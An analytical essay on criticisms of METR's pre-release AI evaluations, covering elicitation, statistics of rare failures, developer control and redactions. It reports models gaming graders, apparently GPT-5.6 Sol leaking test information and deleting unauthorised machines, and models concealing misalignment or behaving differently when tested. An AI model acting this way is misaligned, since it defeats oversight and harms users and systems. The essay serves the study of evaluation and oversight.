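# Criticisms of METR's pre-deployment evaluations of AI models

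## What METR does and what it says its evaluations are

METR (pronounced "meter", short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit that tests the most advanced AI models for abilities and behaviour that could lead to catastrophe. It often tests a model before the public can use it, which is called a pre-deployment evaluation. METR has worked on such evaluations with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, since 2023. The companies take part voluntarily. Because METR is separate from the developers, it counts as a third-party evaluator. Critics say its evaluations are too short, depend too much on the companies' goodwill and do too much to improve the companies' reputations. Part of the dispute comes from disagreement over what an evaluation is meant to be, and METR claims less for its evaluations than many readers assume.

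### From ARC Evals to METR

METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* dates the team's first evaluations with companies, on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, to March 2023. The team wanted to know whether a language model could acquire resources, copy itself and adapt to new obstacles. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) called these abilities "autonomous replication and adaptation" and thought that a system with all of them could have wide-reaching consequences that would be hard to foresee.

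ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave ARC, and in December it became a standalone nonprofit named METR (METR, *Updates*). That September it also argued for "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits to stronger safeguards as its models reach measured levels of ability. Many developers have since adopted policies based on this idea.

METR's central worry is loss of control. People may build AI systems broadly more capable than themselves, the systems may pursue goals that conflict with human interests, and nobody may be able to stop them. METR thinks this could happen without anyone wanting it, because decision-makers might not see the danger coming, or might see it and fail to coordinate. For practical work METR divides the risk into three questions about a developer:

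- Alignment: what do the company's internal incidents reveal about its models' tendencies, and could training be hiding evidence of something worse?
- Control: could the AI agents at work inside the company do serious harm without anyone catching them?
- AI R&D acceleration: how much does AI already speed up the company's own research? A company whose models do most of its research might improve them faster than people can check them.

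METR's pre-release tests have mostly measured capabilities, because METR thinks current models' limited abilities do more to prevent a catastrophe than their alignment does. It expects alignment to matter more as models become more capable.

### How a test before release works

METR's June 2026 test of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is a fair example of its procedure, which starts with getting access to the model. According to METR (2026), OpenAI provided the final version and a "railfree" version (apparently one without the usual safeguards), both through an API, which lets outsiders send requests to a model while it stays on the company's computers. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts.

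METR has access to models only briefly, such as 10 business days for Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026. METR also does not always see the model at release. Its observations on Claude Mythos 5.2 date from 23 September, and it published them almost seven weeks later, on 9 November (METR, 2026).

A language model by itself only produces text, so METR connects it to agent software, called a scaffold or harness. The software sends the model a goal and a list of actions it may take, such as running a command on a computer. The model chooses an action, the software carries it out and sends back the result, and this repeats until the model submits its work or uses up its budget.

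METR keeps a suite of software tasks for which it has estimates of how long skilled people need, and it adds other tasks depending on the question it is investigating. It tested Opus 5.5 on five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, and another used a dataset for testing conceptual reasoning. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR also used a task named Sunlight, in which the model does open-ended research and writes it up.

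METR scores the attempts and, where it has used the software suite, converts the scores into a time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, introduced the measure. They timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, ran AI agents on the same tasks, and fitted a curve relating an agent's success to the time the people had needed. In its simplest form the curve is

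chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where t is the time a skilled person takes over the task, b sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h the chance is exactly one half. So the time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which the model succeeds half the time.

Suppose a model completes 80% of the tasks that take a programmer 15 minutes, 50% of those that take an hour and 20% of those that take four hours. Its time horizon is one hour. (These invented figures fit the formula with b equal to 1.) The hour is the programmer's time; the model might need only three minutes for the same task. A model with a one-hour horizon can still fail at shorter tasks, as this one does at one in five of the 15-minute tasks.

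Now suppose that METR's agent software had a flaw that kept the model from running its own code before handing it in. The model might then complete only half of the 15-minute tasks, and METR would report a horizon of 15 minutes even though the model's real ability had not changed. Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its full ability, for example with better prompts, better tools or more attempts. Poor elicitation makes a model look weaker than it is, and an evaluator cannot tell from a low score alone whether the model lacks the skill or the test failed to bring it out. In April 2025, METR said it expected that more elicitation effort would have produced higher scores in its test of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time*.

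Scores can also overstate a model's abilities, so METR reads transcripts of what the model did to look for cheating. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, a choice that greatly changed the estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR also asks the developer for information it cannot measure from outside, and this part of the work has grown. For Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied primarily on background knowledge of earlier models and on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of the Anthropic team that tracks AI R&D. METR used its own test runs to complement this information, so much of the evaluation was a judgment about evidence from the developer. One likely reason is that models are approaching the highest capability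 levels the tests can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

Finally, METR drafts a report, which the company reviews on terms that have varied between engagements. METR then publishes it, sometimes as part of the system card, the document in which a developer describes a new model.

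### Four kinds of engagement

People often use "METR's evaluations" to mean everything METR does with AI companies. That includes at least four different activities, and a criticism of one may not apply to another.

In its pre-release test of Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September 2026, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing the model. METR takes no payment for such work. It also tests some models after release without the developer's help, including several from the Chinese developer DeepSeek.

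A risk report is a developer's own assessment of how large the catastrophic risks from its models are. When METR reviews one, it judges whether the evidence supports the conclusions. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) based their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, only on Anthropic's internal version of its August report. They describe the review as relatively lightweight.

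METR has also assessed several companies at once. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", a set of AI agents running on their own without human knowledge or permission. The report covers 16 February to 16 March 2026, and Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their chains of thought, and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies approved what METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report. The exercise was not timed to a product launch, and METR designed it so that METR or someone else could repeat it at intervals. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) calls this approach much more promising for assessing misalignment than studying one model at its public release.

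The newest arrangement is the embedded assessment, in which outside staff work inside a company with access close to that of employees. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive such access. Anthropic says it aims to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of its systems and its own. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR as one of four organisations in a pilot that gives assessors a secure on-site environment to work in.

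METR's test of Mythos 5.2 relied on API access and some information from Anthropic. METR saw much more internal information for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so it refers readers of the test to that assessment for its broader view.

### Evaluation, audit and certificate

An audit is a formal check against a stated standard, carried out by a body with defined independence from its subject, defined access to the evidence and a duty to report what it finds. An evaluation is a measurement or judgment of what a model can do or tends to do, and requires none of those things. A certificate of safety would go further than either, because the issuer would be vouching to outsiders that a model or company had met the standard, and they would be entitled to rely on it.

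METR describes its work as evaluation rather than auditing. In its Opus 5.5 summary, METR says it was collecting evidence about AI R&D capabilities, was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies, and did not assess the model's alignment. Its GPT-5.6 Sol report came closer to an audit, because METR gave an opinion on whether the model reached a threshold in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on catastrophic risks. But METR added that the public should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

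In its early days, when it was called ARC Evals, METR wrote on its home page that it might one day certify companies that showed commitment to making their systems safe before building or deploying them. Readers therefore had some reason to think it was an auditor. After changing its name, METR clarified that it had not intended to claim that it had audited anything, and that nobody should consider it to have "audited" GPT-4 or Claude. It described those projects as informal pilots of what an audit might involve, or research collaborations.

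METR gave several reasons. It had worked under non-disclosure agreements, so it had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. No one had formally agreed to consider its results when deciding whether to release a model. It had also lacked the access that a proper evaluation needs. METR could not fine-tune GPT-4, and this further training on particular tasks can bring out abilities that prompting misses. The team also never had the version that OpenAI released. That version had a longer context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and other improvements relevant to the limits the team had seen in earlier versions. OpenAI wrote in its GPT-4 system card that a reliable judgment would require further experiments on the final model.

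METR also said that its top priority was the science of evaluation and that it did not need to become an auditor. It hoped to design procedures that governments, companies or other outside groups could run. It wanted third-party evaluators to have formal arrangements and guaranteed access, but said it had no such arrangements yet.

Nearly all of these reasons concern contracts and access, which companies can change, and some companies have begun to do so. But Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing for herself, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that the science does not yet support talk of "verifying" and "auditing". She points out that companies do not make standardised claims about loss-of-control risk that an outsider could cleanly confirm or refute, and that no settled method exists for measuring whether a powerful system might try to undermine human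 control. If she is right, auditors would lack a standard to audit against even with full access and perfect contract terms.

### The three criticisms

One criticism is that a short test of a finished model cannot show that the model is safe. Apollo Research, another third-party evaluator, makes this criticism in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). METR agrees with much of this criticism, and TechCrunch quoted it as calling such testing "not a sufficient risk management strategy by itself".

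Critics also object that developers control what METR sees and what it may publish. METR partly accepts this too, and says its Frontier Risk Report pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability.

The remaining criticism is that METR's involvement gives AI companies credibility they have not earned, an effect known as safety washing. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not, because it lacks the independence, staff and authority. METR has not conceded this criticism, but it has said that it does not want to safety-wash by accident, and that this is partly why it denied having official oversight of the companies.

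## Can a short test before release show that a model is safe?

METR published a preliminary evaluation of OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, in which it warned that such testing was not enough by itself. TechCrunch reported that METR had tested the models in a relatively short time and only with simple agent software. Both models are now far behind the state of the art, but test windows are still short. METR had API access for 10 business days for its September 2026 report on Claude Mythos 5.1.

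### Why short tests underestimate ability

When a model completes a task without cheating, the evaluator learns that it can do the task. A failure may only reflect poor elicitation. To find out, someone has to read the transcript, fix whatever went wrong and run the task again, and a team with ten days can do this for only some of the failures. Most such fixes turn failures into successes, so a team that stops early will usually report a score that is too low. (Extra time can also lower a score, if someone reading the transcripts finds that a success was really a cheat.)

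OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes evaluations, including OpenAI's own, as a lower bound on capability, because better prompts, further training, longer runs or different agent software might bring out more capability than OpenAI or its outside testers saw.

A claim that a model is safe needs an upper bound on its ability, meaning a level it does not reach. One way to look for this bound is to set very hard tasks and see whether the model fails. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to get a quick upper bound for Claude Mythos 5 using 38 of its hardest software tasks, but did not find one. The model solved some tasks that no public model evaluated by METR had solved. METR concluded that it would have to develop more hard tasks to find the upper bound by testing alone.

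METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. The model sometimes misread subtle instructions, and on an open-ended research task it chose poor measures of success to pursue. The results also fitted the existing trend, and limited evidence from Anthropic supported the same conclusion. The judgment may well have been correct, but METR could not have reached it from the test scores alone.

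### What a clean record can rule out

A model may also be able to do something dangerous but rarely do it, and short tests are bad at finding rare behaviour.

If an evaluator runs a model 300 times, with independent runs, and it does nothing dangerous in any of them, the 95% upper bound on its true rate of dangerous acts is about 1%. At that rate, the chance of 300 clean runs is 0.99^300, or about 5%. The bound is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. The clean record is therefore compatible with as many as 10,000 dangerous acts in a million uses. Lowering the bound to one in a million would require about three million clean runs.

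Some real misbehaviour is rare enough for a short test to miss. OpenAI estimated that in about one in 400 of its employees' coding tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol did something a reasonable user would strongly object to, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. At that rate, a test of 300 similar tasks would include no such case almost half the time.

Small tests catch common problems. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise with internet access and without the usual cyber safeguards. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). At that rate, a test of only ten runs would have about a 90% chance of revealing the problem.

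Other failures appear only in unusual circumstances that nobody planned to test. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems because a configuration error connected a supposedly offline exercise to the internet. Anthropic later searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. One of the four cases dated from January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search missed the relevant transcripts. An outside team with API access and ten days could not have done such a search.

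### Models that recognise a test

The arithmetic above assumes that the model behaves the same way in the test as in use. That assumption fails if the model has evaluation awareness, meaning that it can tell when it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. If the model recognises all 300 runs as tests, the 1% bound applies only to its behaviour when it recognises a test. Its rate of dangerous acts in ordinary use could be 5% or 50%, and even three million runs would not rule this out if the model recognised those too.

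There is experimental evidence that thinking about being tested affects a model's behavior. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the reasoning of OpenAI's o3 while the model was working. Removing passages about being tested raised the rate of covert actions from 13.2% to 24.2%, according to Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026). Inserting such passages lowered the rate from 24.5% to 18.6%. An ordinary test would still have caught many covert actions.

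Evaluators usually look for this awareness by reading the chain of thought, which works only if the model writes its suspicion down. Anthropic also examined the internal activity of its Mythos Preview model. It found signs of awareness in 6.5% of cases, while the model mentioned being tested in only 0.8%. Apollo Research concludes that evaluators should assume evaluation awareness is always present and affects any test that relies only on a model's outputs. It wants outside evaluators to be able to inspect a model's internal activity and suppress the parts that represent being tested. Apollo would itself use this access, but its argument relies on measurements that no evaluator, including METR, could make through an ordinary API.

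More realistic tests are another option. In a method it calls deployment simulation, OpenAI has a new model continue real past conversations. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol very rarely reasoned about grading or monitoring in these simulations, but reasoned about them far more often in some artificial tests, especially ones with impossible coding tasks. But the method needs a large stock of real conversations, which outside evaluators do not have.

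### The test of GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's June 2026 test of GPT-5.6 Sol ran into several of these problems. METR had good access by the standards of such tests. It received the final model, the "railfree" version, the raw chain of thought, a guide to setting up OpenAI's own agent software, and updated answers to a questionnaire from the Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI had to approve METR's post about the test.

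The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the tests that would grade it. In another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR thinks that the wording of the prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate might be different in another setup. The time horizon, meanwhile, depended almost entirely on what METR did with these attempts:

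| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

The first estimate is probably too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating. The last is almost certainly too high, because it counts tasks the model never solved as successes. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a horizon of this length. The top of the resulting interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so any estimate much longer than a day is extrapolation.

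METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not significantly beyond the state of the art, that the model would not enable fully automated AI research, and that it did not reach OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Both are reasonable evidence, but neither is much of an independent check. A trend drawn from earlier models is also least useful for judging a model that departs from it, and an evaluator would most want to detect that kind of model.

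OpenAI had detected cheating and concealment by the model and told METR about them. METR found this somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that OpenAI would also detect worse tendencies, such as systematic power-seeking. METR credited OpenAI with monitoring its internal use of the model and with not training the model against its chain of thought, since such training might have taught the model to hide its intentions.

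Transformer, a publication that covers AI, was less reassured. It pointed to Apollo Research's finding that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than its predecessor, GPT-5.5, did. Perhaps Sol was worse at spotting tests, or perhaps it spotted them and had stopped writing this down. In the second case, testers would be unable to tell a model with no catastrophic misalignment from one that was lying successfully. The evidence is mixed, because OpenAI's own tests found slightly more reasoning about grading and monitoring in Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI counted a broader kind of reasoning than Apollo did, and both relied on what the model wrote down.

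Setting Apollo's figures aside, Transformer's objection seems at least partly right to me, because catching a clumsy cheat is weak evidence that the same monitoring would catch a careful one.

METR partly concedes this. It wrote that it might worry more about a future model that misbehaved much less, because that model might have learned to evade detection. Some of the incidents OpenAI reported already included attempts to get another copy of the model to conceal evidence of misalignment. METR's position is coherent, but it means a clean result would not show that a model was safe either. METR says a traditional pre-deployment evaluation cannot determine whether models are merely getting better at evading the monitors, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems.

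### Danger before release

Even a perfect test before release can come too late to prevent some harms. In January 2025 METR argued that testing before release makes sense for cars, toys and medicines, where the main risk is to the customer, but that a powerful AI model can endanger the public while it is still inside the company. Thieves could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and run it themselves. Employees could misuse it in secret. The model could also pursue goals of its own during internal use or even training, for instance by sabotaging research or copying itself to outside computers. The risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist, even if the company withdraws the model from sale.

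A test timed to a model's public launch does nothing about misbehaviour during internal use in the weeks or months before. GPT-5.6 Sol provides mild examples. OpenAI reports that an internal user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. When the model could not find them, it picked three others without asking, killed the processes running on them and removed working files, stopping only after the user objected. In another case, it copied login credentials between machines without permission. OpenAI saw no sign that such actions were part of a broader plan, and nothing catastrophic followed.

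METR still called testing before release probably necessary, since it can prevent harm by outside users, such as cybercrime. It also wanted companies to test for dangerous abilities before widespread internal use, forecast abilities before training, protect the weights, monitor internal use and tell the public more. Companies can move the tests earlier, and there are some signs of a shift in that direction. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, has a section on a review process that precedes internal deployment.

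### When a crude test is enough

The main reply to the critics is that a test need not be precise if the model is far from dangerous. Suppose a catastrophe would require an AI agent to work unsupervised for months, and a test gives the model a time horizon of one hour. The estimate could be wrong by a factor of ten and the model would still fall far short. Whether it had harmful goals would hardly matter, because it would lack the ability to achieve them. This argument assumes that the model is not sandbagging, meaning deliberately failing the test.

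METR has reasoned this way for some time. In October 2025, it reviewed Anthropic's case that Claude Opus 4 posed little risk of sabotage (METR 2025). METR thought the model could in theory be doing a lot of misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's evaluations would not reveal. It still agreed that the risk was low, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because Opus 4 was not very capable. In a May 2026 review of the risks from automated research, METR likewise accepted Anthropic's conclusion but not its evidence (METR 2026).

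The October 2026 review is a harder test of the reply because the models were much stronger. Jurkovic and colleagues examined Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was low as of July 2026. Anthropic could have vetoed their review. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

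Anthropic had argued that a model was very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that the company did not know about. It acknowledged, among other limitations of its case, that evaluation awareness might be more common than it believed and that models might have stronger hidden abilities. The second limitation matters more for the reply, because hidden abilities would undermine the only ground on which METR was willing to call the risk low.

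The reply holds for the models of July 2026, by METR's best guess, but it weakens as models become more capable. It also depends on measuring capabilities well enough to know how much safety margin is left. The Mythos 5 test found no upper limit on the model's capabilities, and the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 20 times the lowest.

There are signs that the margin of safety is shrinking. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment "low rather than very low", citing the incidents in its cybersecurity tests.

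Longer tests would help with elicitation and rare behaviour, but other problems would remain. Cotra points out that when a model does well on alignment benchmarks, it is hard to tell whether training has merely taught it to game them. She also thinks it is hard to bound the risk confidently even a few months ahead. For its October 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, METR had far more access than it gets in a ten-day test. Even so, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR reports that its own researchers and Anthropic's remained significantly uncertain.

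## How far developers control what METR sees and publishes

A developer can refuse or end an outside evaluator's access, choose which information to supply, and block or redact what the evaluator publishes. Since 2025 some companies have given up part of their control over publication, but they still decide whether an evaluation happens, and the evaluator still gets much of its information from them.

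### Getting access and keeping it

AI companies now use outside evaluators more than they did in May 2024, when Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracked their safety practices on his site AI Lab Watch, complained that they barely used them. METR had tested early versions of GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 but, as far as he could tell, had received no special access since. METR lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon as companies it has worked with to pilot risk assessments. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

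A company can withdraw a pledge more easily than it can escape a legal duty, and Gyges objects that Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. METR does not claim otherwise, and it has described how this dependence affected its Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of four companies in early 2026. METR wrote that its work "relies on developing and maintaining strong working relationships with companies". Partly for that reason, it let any participant leave the pilot silently, for any reason, until the participant had approved the non-public information METR wanted to include.

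A company's undisclosed exit can make the industry look safer than it is. Suppose six companies had joined and two had left after seeing METR's private reports on them. The public report would have described only the four that stayed, and readers would have had no reason to suspect that others had taken part. There is no sign that any company left, but under these terms the public would not have been told if one had.

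### Choosing the evidence

An evaluator inside the process still has to know what to ask for. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) illustrates this difficulty. On 20 August 2025, Anthropic gave a small METR team a draft of its case that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed little risk of sabotage, including the redactions it planned to make. Anthropic also shared a critique by its own stress-testing team and sample data from earlier alignment tests.

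METR then sent Anthropic an "assurance checklist" of assumptions to confirm, including that nobody had trained the model to silently reduce a dangerous capability, that METR was reading the model's raw reasoning rather than a summary, and that Anthropic knew of no other essential fact about the model that METR lacked.

In one of its answers to METR, Anthropic indicated that it had put negligible training pressure on the chain of thought. Such pressure can teach a model to hide its intentions. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. METR's question prompted the correction, but METR got it only because Anthropic looked for evidence against its own earlier statement and shared what it found.

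METR also wanted to interview employees who had not seen Anthropic's answers. Anthropic put out an open call for volunteers and let METR contact them and other staff privately, but by the time METR published, it had interviewed only one person. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview is a weak check. If one in five knowledgeable employees knew that an answer was false, interviewing one of them at random would miss it 80% of the time. METR also could not directly verify Anthropic's estimates of the increase in effective computing power that went into newer models.

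METR acknowledged that it had needed to assume good faith for many of Anthropic's claims, and that its practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

The same dependence appears in later work. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied substantially on non-public evidence about automated research, including internal tests, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how its models were being used. METR thought the survey provided little information about the overall level of risk because of its sample size and the framing and coarseness of its questions. But METR did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave the underlying evidence out of the report.

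Employee-like access should help, because an evaluator who can look through internal systems does not have to guess which questions to send. Anthropic has given six METR employees company equipment, workspace and the use of internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). But access does not guarantee that evaluators have a good method for telling whether a model is misaligned. In the same article, Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, cautions that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

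### Approval, vetoes and redactions

Developers' rights over METR's text have differed a great deal between engagements, even within the same year:

| Engagement | Access | Developer's rights over the text | What METR disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, August 2025 | The model and its reasoning; answers to an assurance checklist | Review and approval | The kinds of material it had redacted, and that its conclusions did not change |
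| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | Unredacted report, internal documents, written answers, interviews | Review before publication | That Anthropic changed nothing; the checklist answers stayed private |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models, with chains of thought; internal information | No approval of the public report; each company could redact or anonymise its own information | Redactions that METR considered highly relevant |
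| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Two versions of the model through an API; raw chain of thought; questionnaire answers | Review and approval | That OpenAI could have blocked some conclusions but changed none |
| Review of Anthropic's August risk report, October 2026 | Anthropic's internal version of the report | Veto | That examples missing from the public version made the monitoring look weaker |
| Embedded assessment at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Close to an employee's | No veto; some redactions | METR is to publish the results |

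METR's terms with developers have improved, but unevenly. No company had the right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, which METR published in May 2026. A month later, OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic could have vetoed METR's October review, but by the time METR published it, Anthropic had already announced an embedded assessment without a veto.

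METR conducted its October 2025 review and its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol under non-disclosure agreements. It has described roughly the same informal understanding in both cases, that the company would check for confidential information but not judge METR's conclusions about risk. METR said it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result of these checks. But an informal understanding would not have bound a company that disliked the findings. METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about GPT-5.6 Sol that depended on non-public information. METR could freely publish only the parts based on information that had since become public.

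Some of the redactions seem minor. After the GPT-5 evaluation, METR staff member Lucas Sato listed what METR had taken out: details and wording of the assurance checklist, some longer extracts from the model's reasoning, and context about an interim report METR had given OpenAI on 1 August. He wrote that none of this had affected METR's conclusions.

For the October 2025 review, Anthropic asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered their scope, Anthropic's stated reasons, the balance between Anthropic's interests and the public's, and whether the missing material mattered to any disagreement. The redactions concerned how Anthropic filters data and trains models, how its generations of models differ, and the status of internal research. METR found them reasonable on balance and confirmed that the public text marked every redaction. It also asked Anthropic to summarise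 some redacted evidence on how capable Opus 4 was compared with an earlier model, and Anthropic added a description of what it had shared. Readers therefore had an assessment of the redactions from outside Anthropic, though they still had to trust METR's judgment.

*Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto publications by METR's embedded team, but EconoTimes notes that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI's terms for its embedded assessors are broadly similar to METR's at Anthropic. The assessors publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

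### Self-restraint without a veto

The companies had no right to approve the Frontier Risk Report, which makes it a useful test of how much formal rights matter. METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and made small edits for accuracy or to add information. The report's conclusion was uncomfortable for the companies, since METR judged that AI agents inside them plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not to make them highly robust.

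Still, METR held some things back. It set a relatively high bar for contesting a company's redactions. Companies removed several interesting details that supported METR's main claims, and METR did not mark these redactions because it did not consider the details important enough to its conclusions. It tried not to invite comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it also left out unflattering claims that were "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to the core assessment.

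METR listed that last decision among the effects of needing good relationships with the companies. This suggests that METR held unflattering claims to a stricter standard than flattering ones, beyond the ordinary editorial practice of leaving out claims it could not defend. The pressure remains even if a company has no veto, because the company can still decline to take part next time. METR says it stands by its conclusions, and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

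METR may censor itself to some extent, but it has still publicly criticized the arguments of companies whose cooperation it needs. In May 2026 it wrote that Anthropic's section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and METR's October review criticized the evidence on misalignment even more harshly.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR mentioned redactions only if it thought them highly relevant to its conclusions. Under the approach it published on 14 October 2026, METR has the right to include a redaction summary, which states whether a company used its redaction rights and whether any finding depended significantly on what the company removed. METR had to use that right three weeks later.

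### The assessment of Anthropic's research

On 5 November 2026 METR published its assessment of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, along with a review of what Anthropic's August risk report had said about this. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half people working full-time. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free tokens (units of model use), which it used mostly to analyse data.

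Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, and was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. It thought factors other than AI had probably mattered more in the speed-up in late 2025.

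The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. Anthropic calculates the scores itself, including those for models it has not released. Bot Mutiny gives METR's estimate that these scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. A reader with only the public numbers could therefore reasonably believe that the speed-up was modest or that it was very large.

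METR had other evidence that might have settled more of this, but it could not publish most of it. Although METR was free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, it reported that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the most informative evidence. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

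METR's conclusions in November depended on the missing material, whereas in the GPT-5 evaluation METR could say that they did not. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, took METR to be implying that it had a stronger argument than the one it was allowed to make publicly. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones.) He noted that Anthropic had also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, and outsiders would like to check that claim.

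Even readers who trust METR's competence cannot be sure of its conclusions, because much of the redacted evidence was ambiguous. Two careful researchers could disagree about the same confidential data, and readers have only METR's interpretation.

### "Not yet by a factor of 2"

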